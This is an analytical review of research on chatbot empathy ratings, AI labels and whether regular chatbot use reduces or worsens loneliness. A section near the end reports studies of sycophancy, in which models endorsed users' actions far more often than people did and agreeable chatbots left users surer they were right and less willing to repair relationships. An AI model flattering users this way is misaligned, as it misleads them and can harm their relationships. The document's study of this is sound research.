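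The Toronto experiments also disclosed the true source, and their results match those of Wenger and colleagues. So when people know a reply comes from an AI, they seem to rate it as empathic as a stranger's written reply, or somewhat more so. The exception among live conversations is Liu and colleagues' study, where chatbots marked "Bot:" scored lower on empathy than human partners.

The "AI empathy choice paradox" may partly reflect how connected participants felt to the responder and how authentic the reply seemed, which the ratings in the table leave out. The AI had no reliable lead over the better human replies on either measure.

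### When an AI label does no harm, or helps

The label does not always have an effect. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 participants share good news with a supportive or less supportive partner. How participants felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, but not on whether they believed it was a human or a chatbot.

An AI label can help someone who is embarrassed. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, had 600 people act out arriving late for work and being scolded by a rude supervisor. They all then heard the same recorded message of support, supposedly from either a coworker or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5, d = 0.44) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73, d = 0.57). A second study with 1,099 people found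 the same pattern when the human was a stranger on a support hotline. In a third, 448 people wrote about a bad encounter of their own to a real person or a real AI. Those who wrote to the AI feared judgement less but did not feel significantly better afterwards.

In two further studies, all participants had a live conversation with the same GPT-4o chatbot, but some believed it was a trained hotline worker. Those who knew it was an AI were more likely to say it had exceeded their expectations for empathy (d = 0.28 and 0.35). Participants in one of the studies also rated how effective this kind of support was, and those who knew it was an AI gave higher ratings (3.00 against 2.59 out of 5, d = 0.33).

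This may not contradict Rubin and colleagues, because a partner can exceed expectations without seeming more empathic. Before the conversation, participants had rated the capacity for empathy of AI systems at 2.8 out of 7 and of humans at 6.2. A partner rated 5 under both labels would therefore exceed expectations for an AI but fall short of those for a human. The higher rating for effectiveness is harder to explain this way. Some people who expected a hotline worker may have recognised the chatbot and felt cheated, which would lower ratings only under the human label.

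### A prejudice or a reasonable response?

Researchers disagree about what the label effect means. It could be a prejudice that will fade as people get used to AI. It could also be a reasonable response to relevant information, because a message from a person shows that somebody gave the recipient time and attention, and the same words from an AI do not. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) takes the second view. On this view, a person who makes an effort to empathize now is likely to be there later, which the wording alone doesn't indicate.

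If the AI label's effect is a prejudice that fades, it should be smaller among people who are comfortable with AI, as it was in the data from Yin and colleagues. The label lowered feeling heard by 0.90 points for someone with a neutral attitude to Bing Chat, but made almost no difference (0.08 points) for someone who rated Bing Chat at 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. However, the attitude questions come after the ratings of the reply in the public data file. If participants answered them in that order, a good reply labelled "Bing Chat" may have improved their opinion of Bing Chat, which would produce the same pattern. A positive attitude to an AI also doesn't show that someone is used to it.

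The effect shows no sign yet of fading. Zhao's replication, from late 2025, found an effect at least as large as the original. It used different participants and a different model, so it is a weak test of change over time, but if the prejudice were disappearing quickly, the effect should have been smaller.

Prejudice against AI would explain why AI labels also lower ratings where nobody is looking for care. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 people judged headlines to be less accurate when they had an AI label, even if the headlines were true or written by a human. In the medical study, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability (d = 0.28) as much as ratings of empathy. Distrust of medical advice from an AI may be sensible, since models make mistakes. It is harder to defend in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, which asked recipients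 whether the reply accurately summarised what they had said. Recipients could check this themselves, but the AI label still lowered the accuracy rating by 0.32 points.

But the AI label lowers some ratings much more than others, whereas a general prejudice should lower them all by similar amounts. In the same experiment, the label effect was almost three times as large for connection (0.93 points) as for accuracy, while the source effect was about the same for all four ratings. Rubin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared replies that expressed understanding with replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and Zhao's replication is consistent with this. People seem to lower their ratings most when the rating depends on whether the writer can feel or care. Raveendhran and Foulk's results fit this too, because an AI that cannot care about Dana cannot look down on her either,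 and participants apparently drew both conclusions.

The participants who waited for a human reader are the clearest evidence for the second interpretation. They would receive no reply, so they can't have been underrating an AI's words. They wanted a person to know what had happened to them, and an AI could not provide that however well it wrote.

The claim about effort has less support. Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort the responder had put in. In all four studies, participants rated the AI's effort higher, even though they knew which replies came from an AI. Perhaps they were judging how much work the text would have taken a person. Perceived effort was associated with higher ratings, and in two of the studies the association was stronger for human replies. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.09 more points of feeling heard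 for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. So effort seems to matter more when it comes from a person, but people don't automatically assume that a person tried harder than an AI.

A human label can also mislead people about whether someone cares. Rubin and colleagues' participants gave credit for sympathy that nobody had felt when replies were labeled as human, and a real human partner in these experiments would have been a paid stranger. Inferring care from a human label may be reasonable in everyday life, but it was wrong in all of those conversations.

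The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings better than either alone. People seem to mark down AI slightly on everything, and considerably more on anything that requires feelings. The general penalty could fade as people become more familiar with AI, but the extra penalty would shrink only if they came to believe that AI systems feel something, or stopped minding that they don't.

Two experiments could measure these parts separately. In the first, everyone would read the same reply, labeled as written by a human. The researchers would tell a random half that the writer had spent ten minutes on it and the rest that the writer had pasted in a stock answer. If the stock answer scored as low as a reply labeled as AI, missing effort could account for the whole label effect. In the second, researchers would randomly assign people to use a chatbot regularly or not at all, and measure the label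 effect before and after. A smaller effect among the new users would show that familiarity reduces it, whereas comparing people who already like AI with people who don't cannot show this.

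## Trials that followed people for weeks

Ratings taken right after a conversation don't show whether a month of such conversations would make someone less lonely. Since 2024, several teams have followed people for one to four weeks to test this. Only one of these loneliness trials, at the University of British Columbia (UBC), had some participants text with another person for the whole period. Of the longer trials, it is the most similar to the short comparisons, and the people did better than the AI.

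### What changes when a trial lasts for weeks

Over several weeks, a participant sees a chatbot repeat the same phrases, learns whether it remembers what she said, and finds out whether its advice works. During that time, a human partner can become a friend or stop replying.

Participants in these trials knew when they were writing to an AI, unlike the 22 volunteers in the week-long study by Gressel and colleagues. The results therefore combine the effect of the words with the effect of knowing they came from an AI. This matches everyday use, but a team that finds no benefit can't tell whether the words or that knowledge was responsible.

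More people also drop out of longer trials, and they may leave some groups faster than others. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked one group to chat with an AI for 15 minutes a day for a week and another only to report how lonely they felt. In the chatbot group 23% dropped out, compared with 14% in the other. Suppose the chatbot had no effect, each full group averaged 36 points on a 100-point loneliness scale, and those who left each group averaged 46. The people remaining would average 33.0 in the chatbot group and 34.4 in the control group, so the chatbot would appear to reduce loneliness by 1.4 points.

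Participants who stay in a trial may still skip days. Researchers usually compare participants by assigned group, whether or not they followed the instructions. This *intention-to-treat* analysis keeps the groups comparable, but it shrinks the measured effect. If the instructions persuade only half of a group to talk to an AI every day, and this makes them lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, the whole group will be lonelier by 0.05 on average.

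Participants in short studies mostly rate the partner or the conversation, while those in long studies answer questions about their lives, and most of what affects those answers has nothing to do with the study. Dana may feel heard by a chatbot every evening and still be lonely because she hasn't told her husband about her job. Effects on loneliness will therefore usually be much smaller than effects on ratings, so researchers need many more people to detect them.

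### How researchers measure loneliness

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. Having many friends or living alone doesn't by itself determine whether someone is lonely. Most of the trials measured loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles developed in the 1970s.

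The 20-item version includes statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and respondents say how often they feel that way. There are also eight-item and three-item versions. In the shortest, respondents say how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 (hardly ever or never), 2 (some of the time) or 3 (often), so totals run from 3 to 9. Three questions suit a survey of thousands of people, but many small changes in loneliness won't alter any of the answers.

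The time frame of a loneliness question matters more than the number of items on the scale. Someone asked how *often* she feels left out has to make a judgement about her life, which 15 minutes of chat should hardly change. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt at that moment, on a 100-point scale, before and after a conversation. This *state loneliness* can fall within minutes and return by the next morning. A chatbot could therefore reduce state loneliness every day for a month without reducing how often people say they feel left out.

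Some researchers also ask how many dinners people ate alone in the past week, or how often they met friends. These questions measure isolation, which can increase without people feeling lonelier. People may count dinners more reliably than they judge their feelings, although the count still depends on memory.

### A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 296 students in their first semester at university, when many have left old friends and not yet made new ones. They randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities on the messaging app Discord for two weeks. One group texted a first-year student they didn't know. Another texted Sam, a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini and instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third group wrote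 a one-sentence journal entry each day.

The journal group shows what would have happened without a partner. New students may become less lonely anyway as the semester goes on, and filling in a daily survey might affect how they feel. Both changes should also appear in the journal group.

The students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and again on Day 15. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student, and by about 2% both among those who texted Sam and among those who kept a journal. Only the decrease with a fellow student was statistically significant. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that students who texted a fellow student also ended up less lonely than those who kept a journal.

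The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. Researchers can score the 20-item version from 20 to 80 or from 0 to 60. A drop from 40 to 36.4 on the first scale is a 9% improvement. The same answers on the second scale would give a drop from 20 to 16.4, an 18% improvement. The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem, provided they started at similar levels. The decrease with a human partner was more than four times as large as with Sam.

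The amount of contact can't explain this, since students in both texting groups sent an average of eight to ten messages a day. The researchers also analysed the messages and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were in a less negative mood after texting Sam than after writing in the journal. So the AI had its usual advantage in expressed empathy and improved how students felt on the day, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than students who had written one sentence a day.

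Li suspects that students needed a chance to give support as well as receive it. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because they may have seen no point in comforting software. Researchers could test the idea by randomly assigning pairs of students either to take turns supporting each other or to have one student do all the listening. If giving support matters, the students who only received it should benefit less.

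A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. At the end of the trial, a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details, while very few of those paired with Sam kept writing to it. Meeting a possible friend is a good reason to report less loneliness on Day 15, however that person writes. In that case, the trial compared an AI with a possible friend on the same campus, and a human stranger in another country might have done no better than Sam.

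The human pairs also had an advantage because they met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. A future trial could remove this difference by having every student meet a peer in person before being randomly assigned to text that peer or a chatbot. More partners would also help. If the three groups were about equal in size, there were only about 50 human pairs, and the two scores within a pair are not independent.

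Most participants were not very lonely at the start, and students have many other opportunities to meet people. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. GPT-4o mini was also a small model even when it was new. A current model might remember more and repeat itself less, but expressing more empathy seems unlikely to change the result on its own, since Sam already expressed the most.

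Li (2025), an earlier thesis on the same trial, is titled *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*. Li and colleagues' journal article more cautiously phrases the title as a question. Both describe the results as "initial evidence".

### A day and a week with a companion chatbot

De Freitas and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about *AI companions*, chatbots that offer friendship or emotional support instead of help with tasks. In the first of three relevant experiments, participants spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI that ran on a version of GPT-3, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing.

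State loneliness fell by 6.8 points out of 100 among the 54 people who knowingly chatted with the AI and by 7.1 points among the 46 who chatted with a person. It fell by a non-significant 3.1 points among people who used YouTube and rose by 4.9 points among those who did nothing. The researchers describe the AI as "on par" with a human, but with so few people, the published test statistics are compatible with a difference of roughly 7 points in either direction, as large as the whole improvement. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when those people were included.

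The week-long experiment used GPT-4, with instructions to be caring and friendly and a memory of earlier conversations. The 314 people who completed all seven days reported how lonely they felt before and after each daily chat. Their average fell from 36.6 to 30.7, and the decrease was significant every day. After chatting, they were also about 5 points less lonely on average than the 362 people in the control group. Dropout would have to be much more selective than in the example above to produce a gap that large on its own, and the results were similar when the researchers included people who had dropped out.

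But the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next chat. The control group averaged about 36 (30.7 plus the 5-point gap), about the same as the chatbot users before their daily conversations. Loneliness fell in both groups over the week, by 1.4 points a day in the control group, and the gap between them didn't widen.

The abstract of the 2024 working paper says that an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), refers instead to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Anyone who cites the working paper as evidence of a lasting benefit is relying on a claim that the authors have since narrowed.

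In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues examined why a conversation helps. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to a 15-minute chat with one of three versions of GPT-4: a warm companion, a helpful but unemotional assistant, or a limited chatbot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants then rated how well the chatbot performed and how heard they felt, with statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes".

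| Version of the chatbot | Feeling heard (0–100) | Decrease in loneliness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | 70.6 | 8.7 |
| Assistant | 24.9 | 2.1 |
| Limited chatbot | 11.5 | −0.5 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did. The researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attributed 6.1 of those points to feeling heard, and performance seemed to matter less.

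The experiment is good evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than an unemotional one, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard was the reason. The researchers didn't assign anyone to feel heard, and participants answered both sets of questions within minutes, so something else the companion did well, such as being entertaining, could have improved both scores. Feeling heard may explain why people felt better after a single 15-minute conversation, but De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether it protects anyone from loneliness over a week.

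### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The remaining trials had no human partner, so they can't show whether AI does better or worse than a person. They tested whether regular conversations with a chatbot change people's social lives.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). All nine resulting groups used the AI.

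Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the study had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, the control group also became less lonely over a week without talking to any AI.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their initial loneliness. They also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so this doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, though news reports often present it that way. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might both talk to ChatGPT more and become lonelier. In a 12-month survey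 by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, loneliness predicted later chatbot use, and vice versa.

In the first version of the paper, the team also reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. That analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, but the assigned version affected this time, which was 4.4 minutes with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the benefit of random assignment, just as dropping people who guess their partner correctly can. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the main result is the association with voluntary use.

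### Three weeks with Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or, in a control group without AI, to play word games on their own. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The participants completed the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale four times, along with questionnaires about their social health and relationships. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on any of these measures.

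With about 90 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.41 in final scores. Adjusting for each person's starting score lowers the detectable difference to about 0.25 if initial and final loneliness correlate at 0.8. The result therefore makes a large benefit or harm unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives. They call this a possible cause for concern. But their main measure of impact didn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. On a scale where 4 was neutral, a 7 for helpful and a 1 for harmful both counted as an impact of 3. People who liked Replika and felt it had helped them with their friends would produce the same pattern as people it had harmed.

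### More than 12,000 adults in France

The largest of these trials found harm. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

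The three economists' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), dated 3 January, says that a survey company recruited adults living in France. Participants were to talk about their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns with any AI tool they liked, such as ChatGPT or Mistral's Le Chat. The researchers never saw the conversations, and participants kept their own record of the days on which they had one. Before and after the four weeks, everyone answered the three-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, a separate question about loneliness, and questions about life satisfaction, mood, meals eaten alone and meetings with friends or relatives.

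The researchers did not predict a particular result. Conversations with an AI might help people understand their feelings and give them the confidence to see others, but they might also replace a call to a friend or encourage people to dwell on their problems. Compared with the control group, people assigned to the conversations became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. On average, they still found the conversations pleasant.

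The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a study this large can detect very small effects. The economists had planned for about 8,000 people to complete the study, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. With 12,365 people, the detectable effect would be about 0.05. At 0.06, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would be lonelier than one from the control group about 52% of the time. If scores on the three-item scale had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, one person in ten moving one answer up by one step would produce the same difference. A significant result could therefore mean anything from a barely measurable harm to a serious one.

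The effect could also be small on average but larger for some people. The economists planned to compare people who were already lonely with those who were not, and single people with those living as couples. They also planned to correct for testing many outcomes at once.

The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the daily task, because people in the control group weren't asked to reflect on their concerns every day. If thinking about one's problems for 28 days makes people gloomier, keeping a diary might have had the same effect. A third group that wrote about the same topics without an AI would have tested this, as the journal group did in Li and colleagues' study. Louis Fréget, one of the economists, told Fortune that conversations with an AI might in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, but this is his conjecture about the cause.

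In Fortune's account, Osmonbekov also says participants thought their conversations had gone better than they would have with a human. The trial didn't make that comparison. Its plan includes a question about how pleasant people found their personal conversations with AI, but no conversations with humans.

### What could explain the disagreements

| Trial | Comparison group | Time with the AI | AI | Loneliness |
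|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Texting a peer, or a journal | 8–10 messages a day, 2 weeks | GPT-4o mini as a supportive friend | Same as with the journal, higher than with a peer |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Daily questions only | 15 minutes a day, 1 week | GPT-4 as a caring companion | Lower just after each chat |
| Fang and colleagues | Other ways of using ChatGPT | At least 5 minutes a day, 4 weeks | GPT-4o | No significant difference between versions |
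| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | At least 10 minutes a day, 3 weeks | Replika | No significant effect |
| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | At least one short conversation a day, 4 weeks | Participant's choice | Higher than in the control group |

The sharpest apparent conflict, between the week-long companion study and the French trial, arises mostly because they measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues measured it in the minutes after a chat, while Fréget and colleagues measured it at the end of a month. Both results can be true of the same person, who might feel better every evening after talking to an AI but gradually see less of her friends. Li and colleagues observed part of this pattern in a single trial, where participants' mood was better on the day but their loneliness did not decrease lastingly.

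Sample size could explain why only the French trial found harm. The trials by Guingrich and Graziano and by Li and colleagues, with about 100 people per group, were too small to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so their null results don't contradict a small harm.

The control groups differ in a way that could matter even in larger samples. One played word games for the same ten minutes a day that others spent with Replika, while the French control group kept that time for themselves. If an AI makes people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others, word games would do the same, and comparing the two would show no difference. Ten minutes a day seems too little to explain the extra dinners alone, but a conversation with an AI can also remove the reason for calling someone, which a word game doesn't.

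Differences between the AI systems are harder to assess. In a single session, a warm companion relieved loneliness four times as much as an unemotional assistant. The French participants used whatever tool they liked, so they may have missed a benefit that a companion designed to be warm would have given them. But Sam was designed to be warm, and it did no better than a journal over two weeks. The French trial took place in 2026, when participants could use newer models than any in the other trials, so outdated models are not a good explanation for its result.

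None of the five trials selected people for being severely lonely or cut off from others, the group AI companions might help most. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but doesn't describe a control group. Loneliness also fell among people in the five trials who had no chatbot, so the New York participants could have become less lonely without one.

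*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, reports a trial that took AI away instead of adding it. The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person.

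Most of these participants used AI mainly for productivity, and few sought comfort from it. When they went without it, they reported asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to ChatGPT. Using AI could therefore make people lonelier even if every conversation is pleasant and empathic, because it removes some of their reasons to talk to other people.

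## What a rating after one conversation can say about long-term effects

Researchers can ask Dana how heard she felt within a minute of the end of her conversation, but they would have to follow her for months to learn whether such conversations make her less lonely. Medical researchers often face the same problem and may use a *surrogate outcome*, a quick measure that stands in for a slow one. For example, they may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long the patient lives.

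Feeling heard can serve as a surrogate for later loneliness only if two conditions hold. First, people who feel more heard after the first conversation must tend to be less lonely later. Second, whichever kind of partner makes people feel more heard must also leave them less lonely later. A comparison of AI with humans depends on the second condition, which is harder to meet.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, the surrogate met the first condition but failed the second. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. Researchers randomly assigned patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug to receive either that drug or a placebo. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had also harmed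 the heart in ways that a count of extra beats did not show.

The same could happen with ratings of a conversation:

effect on later loneliness = (effect on the rating × change in loneliness per rating point) + effects that bypass the rating

Suppose an AI makes people feel 0.5 points more heard than a volunteer does, and each extra point lowers later loneliness by 2 points out of 100. Based on the rating alone, we would expect the AI's users to end up 1 point less lonely than the volunteer's group. But if they also see less of their friends, and this makes them 3 points lonelier, they end up 2 points lonelier than the volunteer's group.

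Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in 1989. Once researchers account for the surrogate, the treatment should make no further difference to the slow outcome, so the last term in the formula must be zero. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives a looser requirement, that the surrogate should predict the treatment's effect on the main outcome. Even that looks doubtful for chatbots, since the students who texted Sam got more empathic messages than those who texted a peer but ended up no less lonely than those who kept a journal.

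### The appeal of a warm chatbot fades

A high first rating may partly reflect novelty. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion and acted as if they were building a friendship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

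After the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings had fallen for the warmer versions and risen for the colder ones. A study that stopped after one conversation would have overstated the lasting difference almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings did not show this change.

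Whether feeling understood also fades is less clear. In the same trial, Kirk and colleagues found that participants' sense of being understood by the AI and connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that feeling understood rose slightly over three weeks, even though their chatbot did not retain earlier conversations. The results may differ because half of the participants in the first trial discussed politics, and because its measure combined understanding with connection.

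Kirk and colleagues also measured loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks. Participants felt about 10 points more understood by the warmer versions, but their combined score for social health was little or no better than with the colder ones (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). The trial had no human partners, so it tests feeling understood as a surrogate for social health only in comparisons between AIs.

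A measure taken right after a conversation can also overstate lasting harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a personal problem and the rest about hobbies. Those who discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being straight afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later.

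### Regular users know who is answering, and can leave

People who open ChatGPT know they are writing to an AI, and in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, an AI label cancelled the AI's lead in how heard people felt. A lead found among people who don't know a response came from an AI can therefore disappear before long-term use begins.

Researchers could label the AI truthfully from the start, but beliefs about AI also change with use. After four weeks, participants who had talked to the warmer versions rated the AI 14 points out of 100 higher as a friend than those who had talked to the colder ones. They were also somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious and has feelings. Kirk and colleagues did not find this difference in people who had only one conversation. If the label lowers ratings because people think an AI cannot care, it may lower them less after people have talked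 to a warm AI for a month.

Trials pay people to keep talking to their assigned partner, whereas ordinary users can stop. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but those who had used it for companionship or confided in it were no more likely to have continued than others.

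A good first conversation may matter mostly because it brings people back. If further use helps them, a higher first rating will correctly indicate a better long-term effect. If each month of use makes them slightly lonelier, the chatbots with the best first ratings could do the most harm. But ratings predict only imperfectly who returns, since people often choose a human even when they rate AI replies higher.

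### Time and talk that would have gone to other people

Time with a chatbot may replace time with friends, and a rating of the chatbot would not show this. In the follow-up survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations gives a drop in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use.

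Even this small figure may not reflect an effect of chatbots. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. Someone whose friends have moved away, for example, may turn to a chatbot because she already has fewer people to see. Almost two-thirds of the original participants, and an especially large share of heavy users, were also missing from the follow-up.

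The French trial provides better evidence of displacement, because the researchers randomly assigned the conversations and participants then ate more dinners alone. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people assigned to an agreeable chatbot spent no more or less time with others than people assigned to a neutral one. Because both groups used a chatbot, we can't tell from that comparison whether using either one changed how much time people spent with others.

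Even a short conversation can also make people less inclined to talk to someone else. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the agreeable version felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26) and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). Dana might not tell her husband on Monday because she already felt heard on Sunday evening.

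Talking to a chatbot could also help someone have a difficult conversation with another person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with an AI were more likely to have it afterwards than those who used the AI for something irrelevant. Whether a chatbot replaces a conversation or prepares someone for it may depend on what the chatbot encourages, which a question about feeling heard doesn't measure.

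### When agreement feels like understanding

People may also feel heard because a chatbot tells them they are right. Researchers call an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

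The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable chatbot or one that did not simply endorse what they had done. People who talked to the agreeable one became more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

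The comparison chatbot may have contributed to that result by pushing back. Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared an agreeable chatbot with an impartial one in a single-conversation study of 1,099 people. They found that the agreeable one did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. One conversation with an agreeable AI may therefore do less harm than the first experiment suggests.

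Over three weeks, however, people assigned to the agreeable chatbot felt more understood by it than people assigned to the neutral one did, but were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). They felt no more understood by the people in their lives. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory outcome. They had also chosen topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

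Users don't seem to avoid agreeable chatbots. When 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging version without knowing which was which, 54.6% preferred to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Some of the AI's lead over humans in empathy ratings could come from agreeing more often. A friend who tells Dana, "He'd want to know, and it'll be harder next week," might score lower than a chatbot that tells her to take all the time she needs, even though the friend may help her more.

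### A year of chatbot use and isolation

Most trials last a month or less, so evidence about longer periods comes mainly from surveys. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

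People who became more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. The researchers measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more use did not predict a significant fall in connection.

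Simply comparing users with non-users would reveal little, because lonely people may use chatbots more for years without the chatbots having any effect on them. An analysis of changes within people avoids this by comparing each person with herself. It estimates everyone's usual level of isolation and chatbot use, and keeps only the departures from it:

isolation now = a × isolation four months ago + b × chatbot use four months ago + unexplained change

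Each term here is the difference between a person's level at that time and their usual level. If Dana's isolation is usually 3 out of 7 and her neighbour's is usually 5, that 2-point gap doesn't affect b. The coefficient b is positive if Dana's isolation tends to rise above her usual 3 after months in which she used a chatbot more than usual. Including her earlier isolation accounts for the possibility that she was already more isolated than usual when her use went up.

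This removes the influence of anything about Dana that stays the same, such as shyness, but not of things that change. If her marriage deteriorates over eight months, she may first write to a chatbot more and later feel more isolated, even if the chatbot has no effect. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moves, but a marriage can deteriorate without one. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

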